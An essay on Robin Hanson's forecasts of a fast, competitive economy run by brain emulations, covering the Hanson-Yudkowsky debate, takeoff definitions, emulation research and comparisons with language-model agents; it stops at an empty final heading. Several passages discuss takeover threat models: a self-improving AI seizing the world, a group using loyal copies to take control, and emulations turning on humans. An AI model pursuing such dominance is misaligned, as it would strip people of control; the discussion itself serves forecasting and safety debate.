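# Brain emulation forecasts of a fast, competitive economic takeoff, and how far they apply to language-model agents

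## What emulation-first forecasts are

Emulation-first forecasts are predictions about what happens to the economy if engineers learn to copy human minds onto computers before anyone learns to design an artificial intelligence of similar ability. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has published such forecasts since 1994. He expected software copies of particular people to take over most paid work and the economy to grow far faster than it ever has, with many owners competing and none in charge. Carl Shulman, a writer on machine intelligence, argued instead that copyable minds would let one group dominate the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on the subject, largely agreed with Shulman but thought a designed program that rewrites itself was the likelier danger.

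Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and the machine workers that companies hire out in 2026 are language-model agents. These are programs built on a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text), and they carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Their abilities come from training on human writing and on practice tasks rather than from a brain scan, but like emulations, they are software that their owners can copy.

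### How an emulation would work

An emulation is a computer model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. It is also called an "upload", an "em" or, in Hanson's 2008 blog posts, a "bot". To make one, engineers would scan a brain to record its cells and their connections, model how each type of cell responds to signals, and run the combined model on a computer with some kind of eyes, ears and hands.

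Hanson usually explains the idea through old software. Suppose a company depends on a program that runs only on an obsolete computer. A programmer could watch the program, guess how it works and write a replacement, or could write an emulator, which makes a new computer behave like the old one, and run the original program unchanged. The emulator's author must know the old machine well but needn't know anything about the program. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that emulating brains requires cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and signal-processing models for every kind of brain cell. None of these was good enough at the time, but he expected all of them within roughly a century.

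Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, put the idea more exactly. Treat the brain as a system whose state x changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, given inputs I, and whose outputs O depend on the state by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer *simulates* the brain if it starts from nearly the same state and gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It *emulates* the brain if its internal states also correspond to the brain's and change by the same rule. A chatbot that imitates a dead man's letters could at best simulate him, because its internal workings need not match those of his brain.

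Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that chaos is a problem for the strict definition. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny errors in the starting state grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom respond that real brains think coherently despite being noisy. A model whose errors are smaller than that noise would differ from the original only about as much as noise might have changed the original's own behavior.

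Brain emulation does not require a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis is that it is enough to know how each patch of cortex is wired and how it responds to signals, without knowing why it is wired that way. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that a good-enough model of each small unit ought to exist, even if it is hard to find, because physics is local and finite and brain states survive small disturbances. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that non-local effects of quantum gravity matter in the brain, which would make the method fail, but Hanson thought this extremely unlikely. The hypothesis remains unproven, and the 2008 roadmap calls brain emulation "only a theoretical technology".

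People who copy a mind without understanding it cannot redesign it, and Hanson's forecasts assume this limit. He told Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that you can turn emulations on and off, copy them, erase them, run them at different speeds and make a few small tweaks. His emulations get angry, fall in love and chase status as people do.

### Why this would matter to an economy

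The economic argument rests on ordinary properties of software, most importantly that it can be copied. A human contract lawyer takes decades to raise and train. A copy of an emulated lawyer starts work at once with all the original's memories and skills, so the number of lawyers can grow as fast as factories can make computers to run them. According to Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, this rapid growth in labour is the main reason an emulation economy would outgrow ours.

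Copying also makes backups possible. If something destroys an emulation's hardware, its owner can load the last saved state onto a new machine, and the emulation loses only its experience since that save. Emulations can also run faster than people. Hanson calls one that thinks at 1,000 times human speed a kilo-em. He expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Running a kilo-em for an hour would then cost about 1,000 times as much as running a human-speed emulation for an hour, so each thought would cost about the same. He does not think faster minds would add much to economic growth.

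### Takeoff and how it might end

*Takeoff* is the period in which machine minds go from having roughly human ability to dominating the economy or research. If the first emulation good enough to replace a lawyer went on sale in 2060, and emulations did nearly all paid work by 2065, the takeoff would have lasted five years.

An economy's *doubling time* is how long it takes to double its output. At a steady annual growth rate g, it is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, so an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one growing at 7% in about ten. *The Age of Em* describes a world economy that doubles every few weeks. Even if it doubled only once a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

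A takeoff is *multipolar* if it leaves many competing owners or powers, none able to rule the rest. The present world is multipolar, since several states have nuclear weapons and large economies and none can give orders to all the others. The opposite outcome is a *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A world government that no rebels or army could overthrow would be a singleton, whether it was a democracy or a dictatorship.

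How fast a takeoff goes and who holds power afterwards are separate questions. Hanson forecasts a very fast takeoff with a multipolar outcome, a combination that has caused much confusion.

### In what sense the forecast is gradual

Hanson is a gradualist only by comparison with Yudkowsky. In his 1994 article he predicted "a sharp transition", and in the book he expects the whole age of emulations to last a year or two before something stranger replaces it. Yet people often describe his view as gradual. A post on the economics site Econlib, for example, agreed with him that superintelligence would come in a "gradual and decentralized manner", without a sudden "foom" (the debaters' slang for an explosive jump in ability).

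In the scenario Yudkowsky worried about, a program becomes better than people at building AI and builds a smarter successor, which does the same, until within "perhaps weeks or even hours", in the summary by Haggstrom (2013), the AI can take over the world. Hanson illustrated this idea with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose staff use their tools to improve their tools and keep the improvements secret until they can suddenly dominate most industries. He thought this hardly ever happens. In his account, firms sell emulations, rivals copy them, and customers need months or years to rearrange their work around them.

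So *gradual* here means spread through the whole economy by trade and competition, with no sudden local jump, though not necessarily slow in calendar time. Yudkowsky was unimpressed by the distinction and commented on Hanson's scenario, "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity."

Hanson's forecast probably fails a common test for a slow takeoff. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the test in 2018, and AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes it. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth, output rises by only about an eighth in four years, so to pass the test, growth has to speed up a great deal and stay at an intermediate pace for a while before output starts doubling within a year.

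If the growth rate climbs steadily from 3% a year until output doubles every month, it rises about 280-fold, measured in doublings of output per year. That is roughly eight successive doublings of the growth rate. A four-year doubling of output finishes before the first one-year doubling starts only if each of those eight steps takes slightly more than a year, so the whole climb would have to last more than eight years. Hanson set the changeover aside in his book and did not commit to a shorter climb there, but in 2008 he wrote that sped-up workers "should soon speed up the entire world economy", which seems to imply a faster one.

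The historical evidence does not settle the matter. AI Impacts applied the same four-to-one comparison to estimates of past world output and found two apparent failures, both thousands of years ago and one of them around the start of farming, while the Industrial Revolution passed. Hanson treats farming and industry as the precedents for the age of emulations, so his analogy gives some support to both sides, though the oldest figures are very rough.

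The test also has a weakness, because output can jump even when AI progress is slow. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily for years but barely affects total output until it is about to transform everything. Nick Bostrom later set out a cruder scale based only on clock time. On that scale, a takeoff of months or years is "moderate", which is roughly where Hanson's belongs.

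Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as succeeding Hanson as the advocate of gradual takeoff, as machine learning pulled ahead of brain uploading. By Christiano's test, though, Hanson was most likely forecasting a fast takeoff.

### The texts, 1994 to 2018

Hanson's 1994 article in *Extropy*, a small futurist magazine, already contained most of the argument: brains could be ported to computers without being understood, the emulations could be copied, wages would fall, and people should own assets as well as earn a wage. Between 1998 and 2001 he worked on a paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which added machine workers to an economic growth model. As *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* summarises it, output could come to double on a timescale of months.

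Two texts from 2008 turned what had been Hanson's own forecast into a dispute. The first, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's roadmap, grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford that Hanson attended. It covers scanning, modelling and computing power; the workshop deliberately did not address social consequences. The second is Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog debate of November and December 2008, which a research institute that Yudkowsky had founded later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Early in the debate, Hanson wrote that both of them thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded program would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

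On 22 November Hanson posted "Emulations Go Foom", which described how competing firms would bring emulations to market. Shulman replied in the comments that a government or firm could instead use loyal copies to take control. He developed the point in a 2010 paper on what he called superorganisms, groups of related copies willing to be deleted for the group's aims. Hanson's book on the subject, *The Age of Em*, came out in June 2016, and a revised paperback with 18% more text followed in June 2018.

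### How literally to take the scenario

Hanson offered the book as a worked scenario. He assumes that emulations exist and are cheap, then applies textbook results from physics, economics and other fields to work out what their world would look like, including details such as plumbing and swearing. Where he had to choose an assumption, he took the most likely one or a simple one that made the next step easier. For example, he assumes competitive markets with little regulation, a choice he compared to looking for keys under the lamppost, which he says theorists usually do. In the book, he puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand, a figure that Fitch quoted to him.

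That number is the probability that every detail is right. Hanson thought the broad scenario was more likely. He told Horgan that "this scenario may not happen," but that any future with at least a one percent chance deserves a book, and this one met the standard. In the 1994 article he called the scenario "rather likely", and according to the book's summary, the next era is likely to come from brain emulations, sometime in the next century or so.

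Under this method, the predictions also rest on different assumptions, so some can be wrong while others are right. Hanson expects the typical emulation to be a married, religious workaholic because such people are more productive and an emulation has a human mind. He expects a trained worker to be cheap to duplicate because an emulation is a file on a computer.

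## Why emulations were expected first, and what arrived instead

The emulation forecasts assume that brain emulation will arrive before other kinds of capable AI. If engineers learn to build a good enough AI by some other method first, few employers will need emulated workers. In 1994 Hanson defended this assumption by comparing rates of progress. Computer hardware improves quickly, but the brain is one of the most complex systems anyone studies, so a theory of how it produces intelligence could take much longer. We might have computers as powerful as a brain well before we knew how to program one to think. During that gap, copying a brain would be easier than writing a mind from scratch because it would require much less knowledge.

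Hanson expected machines to beat people at many specific tasks in the meantime. His condition was that human labour would stay important, so that output would fall substantially if people worked substantially less. In 1994 he presented this only as a hypothetical, but he later tried to quantify it.

### The progress survey

Hanson worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993. After returning to a conference in the field in 2012, he guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that his own area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, and that progress had not sped up. Over the next five years he put the same question to other researchers who had spent at least twenty years in a subfield. He asked them to judge the subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because defining it in hindsight would favor the areas that did well.

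If AI covers 5% of the distance to human level in twenty years, the whole distance takes 400 years, and at 10% it takes 200. The "two to four centuries" in Hanson's talks comes from this calculation. At the same pace, AI would cover another 25 to 50% of the distance in the century or so that he allowed for emulation, which is presumably why he wrote in the book that other AI would be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived.

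The answers varied a lot. Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20%, Wendy Hall put computer-assisted training below 1%, and Boi Faltings said programs for solving constraint problems had passed human ability long ago. In 2017 Thore Husfeldt estimated less than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand. Little more than five years later, ChatGPT was writing readable explanations for millions of people.

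AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) tested the method. Extrapolating from the answers of Hanson's roughly 15 respondents gave a median wait of 372 years from 2020. Doing the same with 107 answers from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers gave 36 years. Hanson suggested that his respondents were more experienced, and this explains some of the gap. In the larger survey, answers from the eight people with at least twenty years in their subfield gave 142 years, while answers from those with under ten years gave 24.

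A method is not very reliable if its answer changes tenfold depending on who is asked. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already pointed out that researchers asked directly for a date usually said thirty or forty years. She suggested that Hanson's small sample might have come from slow subfields or from people who were hard to impress.

I think the bigger mistake was assuming a constant pace.

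The later answers already showed signs of a change. David Kelley reported in 2015 that big data analysis had sped up only in the last two or three years. In 2016, Henry Kautz reported acceleration in language over the last five years, and Jeff Legault reported the same in robotics. Neural networks trained on graphics chips began to beat older methods in those years, too recently for the change to show in a twenty-year average.

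### Three technologies and their dates

Emulation needs computers, scans and cell models. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that computers would be powerful enough to simulate a network of simple spiking neurons by 2019, and to simulate a more detailed electrical model of each cell by 2033.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added scanning and neuroscience by generating 100,000 random futures. Each future has a required amount of computing power C, which depends on how much detail turns out to matter, and a project budget B of between a million and a billion dollars. It also has a curve M(t) for computing power per dollar, which Sandberg fitted to past data and which eventually levels off. The hardware is ready when M(t) × B reaches C. Serious scanning research starts at some point within thirty years and takes about another decade. Learning to turn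 scans into a working model starts at the same time but has a much wider spread, because nobody knows how hard it is. Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Among the simulated futures in which emulation arrives at all, a quarter have it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% have it before 2040. Sandberg advised readers to take this with "a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When he used a different data set on past computing costs, the median moved only from 2064 to 2059, but neuroscience came last in 51% and hardware in 32%.

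### Why the last technology matters

If scans and cell models are ready while computers are still too expensive, researchers can run a mouse brain and perhaps a monkey brain, and anyone can follow the price of computing to estimate when a human brain will be affordable. The first human emulations would cost more than most of the workers they might replace, so firms would adopt them job by job as hardware got cheaper. Hanson calls this an anticipated, broad transition.

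If scans come last, Hanson expects people to see the change coming, but he also expects a narrow transition, which seems to mean that a few groups start with most of the advantage. Sandberg notes that a small number of scanned brains might then serve as templates for a great many emulations. If cell models come last, Hanson expects the transition to be both narrow and unanticipated. The field might look stuck for decades until one laboratory found the missing piece, and cheap computers would already be available by then. He recommends speeding up research on cell models, which would make this case less likely.

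Sandberg measured how much hardware would already be available by counting the human-speed emulations a million dollars could buy when emulation first became possible. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, a million dollars buys one at most. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, the number is often below a thousand, but in the top quarter of cases it reaches several billion. He doubted that such extreme cases deserved much weight.

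Computing power that is already in place when the software arrives is called a *hardware overhang*. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) describes an argument that Sandberg and Shulman had made about overhang for AI in general. If AI is limited by hardware, the first human-level system will use about as much computing power as its builders can afford, leaving little for extra copies, so growth has to wait for more chips. If AI is limited by ideas, hardware keeps improving while researchers search, and huge numbers of copies can run as soon as they succeed. The takeoff should therefore be gradual if AI arrives early and sharp if it arrives late. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for "a late but smooth singularity", and added that emulations could have the same overhang if neuroscience delayed them.

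Hanson expected ordinary AI to arrive late and smoothly. These expectations were consistent because he didn't think the obstacle was a missing insight. If human-level AI needs thousands of separate tools, each adds a little when it is finished, and no single discovery puts all the spare hardware to use at once. The disagreement is over whether intelligence consists of many small pieces or a few large ones.

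### Where emulation stands

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have complete wiring maps, or *connectomes*, only for small animals, and no simulation reproduces everything that even a worm does.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What simulations have done |
|---|---|---|---|
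| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete maps | crawled in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | matched some eye control and the response to moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete maps for both sexes | matched brain activity in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | modelled pieces such as a 50,000-neuron column of visual cortex |
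| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | ran 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

The fly model is the most impressive of these. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes how a Berkeley group built a model from the fly's real wiring diagram, sent simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons and let the activity spread. Each model neuron computed its firing rate from its inputs, and the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But most of the virtual brain stayed silent, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

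The human simulation, which a team at Fudan University ran in 2024, is further from an emulation despite its size. Its 14,000 graphics chips took ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, which is 1/120th of natural speed. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has.

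The worm is the clearest example of emulation held back by missing data. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, and a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, so computing power is not the obstacle. But a wiring map leaves out most of the numbers that determine how each cell behaves, and scientists have to get those by recording living animals. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons when it is held still, and less than a third when it can crawl, because its head swings too fast for the software to follow.

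Learning is even harder to emulate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay whose author worked out the estimates with the AI model Claude, notes that most existing simulations keep the strength of every connection fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, so it could not learn a job. To measure how connections change over days, scientists would need to image the same living brain repeatedly in fine detail, and today's detailed imaging methods destroy the tissue.

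The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent small-animal projects. Schons guesses that a first convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he allows a further 20 to 50 years for the human. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, built from the data of many individuals. A generic emulation would lack the lawyer's training and memories, which Hanson's employers pay for.

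Computers are not ready either. The 2026 essay estimates that one real-time human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, the chips AI companies used in 2023, mainly to hold the state of all its connections in memory. At 20,000 chips and an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, an emulated lawyer would cost $40,000 an hour. The world's AI chips at the end of 2026, about 40 million H100 equivalents on the forecast the essay uses, could run some 2,000 emulations. These figures are rough, but chips are getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate, and neuroscience has no comparable trend. If that continues, cell models will probably come last, the case Hanson expected to take people by surprise.

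### How language models avoided both problems

A language model begins as a network with billions or more adjustable numbers, set at random. During training, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word). An algorithm then changes each number slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train the network further on practice tasks, rewarding good results.

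Nobody has to write rules of grammar or law into a language model. A network that has learned some law can more easily predict the next line of a legal argument, so training favours such networks. Engineers choose the network's general layout and what to reward, but they understand the finished program little better than they would a scanned brain.

No brain scans are necessary either, because the network learns from what people wrote. But a language model is not an emulation, just as the chatbot that imitates a dead man's letters is not. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on a diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify its writer's brain. So language models can't be copies of particular people, but an employer doesn't need such a copy to get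 a contract drafted.

The two approaches also faced different shortages. Emulation researchers lack data, which they have to extract from tissue neuron by neuron. Language-model developers had an enormous supply of digital text, and for years their scarce input was the computing power to train on it. In 2010, Sandberg reported an objection from critics of early AI forecasts, that good hardware "doesn't tell us how to use it". Large-scale training weakened that objection, since a fairly simple method kept improving as developers gave it more computation and text.

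Language models most resemble Hanson's computers-last case. Capabilities rose with spending on chips, several companies could follow the same recipe, and people who trusted the trend could see roughly what was coming, though most of Hanson's respondents had not foreseen it. The main difference is spare hardware. In Sandberg's model, a project waiting for hardware needs only enough to run one brain, so it has no surplus when it succeeds. A language model takes far more computation to train than to run, so its developer has hardware to spare once training ends.

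Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, because the algorithm must also work backwards through the network. The same chips could therefore read about 300 billion tokens a day. An agent running around the clock at 50 tokens a second uses about 4.3 million a day, so the cluster could run some 70,000 agents as soon as training ended. The real number would be lower, though probably still in the thousands, because chips write tokens one at a time less efficiently than they read them in bulk. Scarce hardware therefore does not prevent an overhang of copies, although the 2010 argument assumed it would. The effect has been softer because each model follows a slightly weaker one that is already running in large numbers.

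### Whether the argument failed or only the estimate

Hanson expected emulations first for two reasons. He thought people would build a working mind sooner if they didn't need to understand it, and he estimated that AI by any other route was centuries away. The estimate was badly wrong, since language-model agents already do paid work, while researchers have not finished emulating a worm.

Hanson's claim about method was more accurate. Designers haven't found a theory of intelligence sooner than he expected, so a wrong estimate alone doesn't explain the outcome. As he predicted, developers succeeded with a method that doesn't require understanding intelligence, but it copies human behaviour instead of the brain's wiring. He was wrong to treat emulation as the only such method. In his talk, he listed three routes to smart machines: the slow accumulation of software, a grand theory that makes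 everything easier, and porting the brain. Large-scale learning doesn't fit well under any of them. It could count as accumulation, since it needed many small engineering improvements, but accumulation would then be much faster than the survey suggested.

Hanson also had a defence that did not depend on AI being less than halfway to human level. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised his estimate of the chance that *The Age of Em* would be a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%. He argued that mental work is so varied that artificial software would take it over gradually, leaving many tasks that brain-like software still did better. Emulations would then take back jobs that people had lost to computers, and the scenario would remain relevant even if emulations earned only 10% of world income. He thought it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to discover a few key insights and quickly build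 a system that beat everyone else's at nearly everything.

No single team did that with language models, so he has been right on this point so far. But the same model can draft a contract, debug a program and tutor a student, which makes it far more general than the collection of specialised tools he had in mind. The timing is a bigger problem for him. The 2026 essay predicts AI that can do nearly all human mental work within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, well before Schons's schedule would produce a human emulation. Such an AI might then help to finish emulation in about a year. Even with its help, scanning and testing real tissue would still take months. Emulations would have to compete from the start with cheap machine workers already in the economy.

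## The case for a fast but competitive transition

In his 2008 post "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson asked whether the first project to emulate a human brain could use its head start to take over the world, and he concluded that it almost certainly couldn't. He left out competition from other kinds of AI by assuming that emulations arrive while no other software can match a person. He then followed emulations from the first investors to a world economy that runs on them.

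### From the first attempts to the first sales

An emulation has little direct value if, after adjusting for its speed, it costs more to run than any human worker earns. One that thinks ten times as fast as a lawyer, for example, breaks even at ten times a lawyer's wage. But exclusive rights to an emulation that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. In the text that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson estimates that society might gain from paying a trillion dollars for a 1% chance of success. Nobody would pay that much, because the winners would keep only a small part of the gain and investors couldn't tell a sound project from the many crazy ones.

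He expects the attempts to begin when a 1% chance of success costs less than $1 billion. If a winner could expect to keep $1 trillion, that chance would be worth $10 billion, ten times its cost, so dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, since few investors tolerate losses for longer, and the others would learn from their failures.

Suppose that 50 groups each have an independent 1% chance of success. There is then about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, but only about a 9% chance that two or more do. The first success would therefore usually come alone, and the size of its lead would depend on how quickly the other groups could catch up.

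Hanson thinks the leading project's rivals would catch up quickly. Once a project has an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, the news gets out and investors invest heavily in its rivals. Rivals using a different method have to retool, but he can't imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so he expects the leader to be at most about a year ahead.

The leader then works to make the emulation cheaper to run. Its engineers test many shortcuts, checking each time that the emulation stays sane. Hanson expects them to cut running costs by several orders of magnitude fairly easily before further savings become hard to find. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do this without understanding how the mind worked, and thought anyone who could would also be able to upgrade it. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more biological detail than it needed, so engineers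 could save a lot by leaving detail out.

Sales of emulations begin when their cost falls well below the wages of some profession with members available to scan. Selling them makes leaks more likely, but the revenue outweighs that risk. Customers then take months or years to accept emulations and reorganise around them, and regulators have to approve them. Hanson had argued in 1994 that learning on the job would also cause delay. A fast emulation can read every relevant book in an afternoon, but people learn most of a job by watching their co-workers, who at first would be humans working at human speed.

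### Why the lead stays small

Hanson's main argument is that human groups leak information. Humans gained an enormous lead over chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy human inventions. Foragers could copy farmers by watching them plant grain, so early farmers gained a smaller lead over their neighbours, and early industrialists gained an even smaller one.

In *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson offered three explanations for this shrinking advantage. One was that each economic era had fewer human generations per doubling of output. On his figures, the forager population doubled about every 250,000 years, or roughly 10,000 generations, and the farming population every 900 years, or about 36 generations. The industrial economy doubles in about 15 years, less than one generation. If a head start lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time,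 the early group has fewer and fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else. Hanson warned that this explanation was sensitive to changes in generation length. Emulations undermine it because an owner can copy one as soon as there is hardware to run it.

He had more confidence in the other two. People got better at sharing information, so they could adopt an invention without its inventors displacing them. They also came to depend on one another across larger areas. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little over the rest of Western Europe, which traded with it, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more over outsiders.

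A commenter on the post objected that anyone can study a plough or a steam engine, whereas the owner of an AI can keep the code on a private server. Shulman also pointed out that companies and armies keep secrets. Hanson answered that he had only claimed that human projects leak far more than humans did to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but a project that leaks far more than humans did could still stay five years ahead. His estimate of one year therefore depends heavily on his guess that there are few ways to emulate a brain.

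Hanson also argued that progress comes mostly from many small improvements. His favourite example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build better tools, which would help them build better tools still. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. A project that kept its emulations secret would lose most of that help.

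Small improvements also make it harder for the same firm to win every stage. Different firms might be the first to make a sane emulation, the first to sell one, and the first to make them really cheap. The later stages depend on managing production and dealing with suppliers, distributors and regulators, and a laboratory that is best at modelling neurons may be mediocre at all of these.

Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors Hanson listed as affecting how far one competitor pulls ahead, such as how much a design depends on a few crucial choices. He added how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, which he thought explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson did not see why this would favour AIs more than human teams with good tools.

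A competitive outcome could still be extremely unequal. Hanson expected the leading firm's owners to become vastly richer than Bill Gates, and thought the leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) estimated that the richest individual's share of the world's wealth would rise 150-fold, from about 0.02% to about 3%, which would still leave about 97% to everyone else.

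### Why growth settles at a new rate

Hanson divides history into *growth modes*, long eras in which output or population doubled at fairly regular intervals. He expects emulations to start another, and does not expect growth to keep accelerating once factories can turn out skilled workers.

In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson explains why growth within an era is steady. Innovators use up the easy ideas first, which slows growth, but a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. In past eras these effects roughly balanced. The economy also has so many parts that a great improvement in one barely changes the total, just as doubling a computer's chip speed makes it only slightly better for writing letters. Emulations would open up many new ways to reorganise minds, but Hanson expected people to use up the easy ones first and find the rest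 very hard.

The last two transitions made growth 60 to 250 times faster. A similar speedup would make an economy that doubles every 15 years double every three weeks to three months, though the article gives a range of a week to a month. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from trend, and would grow a million-fold in the two years after that. Hanson later wrote that his last draft was less certain than the printed opening and said only that such a change "may follow".

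When a questioner at the 2012 talk asked whether such growth would tear society apart, Hanson replied that growth can go only as fast as people can adapt, and that he would predict slower growth if they couldn't adapt quickly. So the short doubling times assume that firms, courts and customers can adapt in weeks.

### What happens to people who live on wages

If an emulation can do a job, humans competing for that job would have to accept a wage close to the cost of running the emulation, which would be far too little to live on. Wages might rise in a few jobs, because some rich customers would still want human servants and entertainers. Most people would have to live on what they own. Hanson expects the wealth of people who own property, or businesses that build or supply machines, to grow about as fast as the economy.

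Suppose a woman earns $60,000 a year in wages and $3,000 from investments, and her wages fall to nothing. To recover her old income, she needs her investments to grow 21-fold, which takes about 4.4 doublings. If the economy doubles every month and her investments keep pace, this takes less than five months. If the economy still doubles every 15 years, it takes about 66 years. Hanson's reassurance therefore depends mainly on fast growth, which would not help someone who owns nothing.

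In 1994, Hanson advised readers to hold mutual funds and real estate and to look for ways to sell a share of their future wages. He also warned that people might choose not to and later ask politicians to fix their mistake.

Owning capital may not protect people if it is the wrong kind. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives the example of landowners, who lost control in the Industrial Revolution when farmland stopped being the main form of capital. A broad investment fund offers some protection against this, provided that the firms building the new kind of capital sell shares to the public.

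### Why emulations might keep the peace

Hanson argued in 1994 that rich humans living among huge numbers of poor, capable emulations may be in less danger than it seems. He compared the threat to short people revolting and killing all the tall people. Many groups could seize power if their members coordinated, but they rarely try. Short people have tall friends, and they know that if they kill the tall, blond people may be next. He added that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or between slaves and masters.

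He advised integrating emulations as fully as possible, having them live and work among ordinary people and borrow and trade through the same institutions. He thought it might be unwise to banish them to space or the sea, tax them especially heavily or treat them as property.

In his 2012 talk, he compared humans to retirees. Workers could kill retired people and take their savings, but they don't, partly because that would threaten the social institutions everyone relies on. Emulations that lend to one another would have the same reason to respect human property, even if they had no human friends.

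The comparison with short people is weaker than the one with retirees. Height varies continuously, so a conspiracy of short people has no obvious cutoff, while everyone would know who was an emulation. Hanson's own forecast also separates emulations from humans. In the magazine article, billions of tiny emulations live in a single skyscraper, at rents that exclude most humans, and think much faster than the people outside. These are the conditions he associated with conflict. Hanson also writes there that his economic conclusions hardly depend on whether machines are slaves, debtors or free, but his argument for peace does.

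Others questioned how much peace depends on goodwill. The economist James Miller replied to Hanson that war is rare today mostly because it is unprofitable, and Shulman noted that the victims of modern genocides have often been prosperous minorities. Hanson agreed that war could be profitable, but saw no good reason to expect it in this scenario.

### Which steps need a human mind

In the 2012 talk, Hanson sorted his predictions by the assumptions behind them. Some, including rapid growth, falling wages and people living on their assets, depended only on "robots". He used that word for factory-made machines that can replace people in most jobs and whose contents can be copied. Others depended on emulations, which remember being human and have human personalities. The steps of the 2008 scenario can be sorted in a similar way.

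| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Dozens of groups invest once a small chance is cheap enough | General economics |
| Rivals are at most a year behind | General economics for the leaks; brain emulation for the small number of methods |
| Running costs fall by several orders of magnitude at first | Brain emulation, because the first model copies unnecessary biological detail |
| Sales begin in one profession and spread over months or years | General economics, though emulation needs a skilled person to scan |
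| Growth speeds up, wages collapse and owners gain | General economics, for any cheap worker that owners can copy |
| Growth settles at a new steady rate | General economics, plus the guess that minds are hard to redesign |
| Emulations respect human property | General economics if the machines own property themselves; human nature for friendship and loyalty |

### Hughes's objections and Hanson's replies

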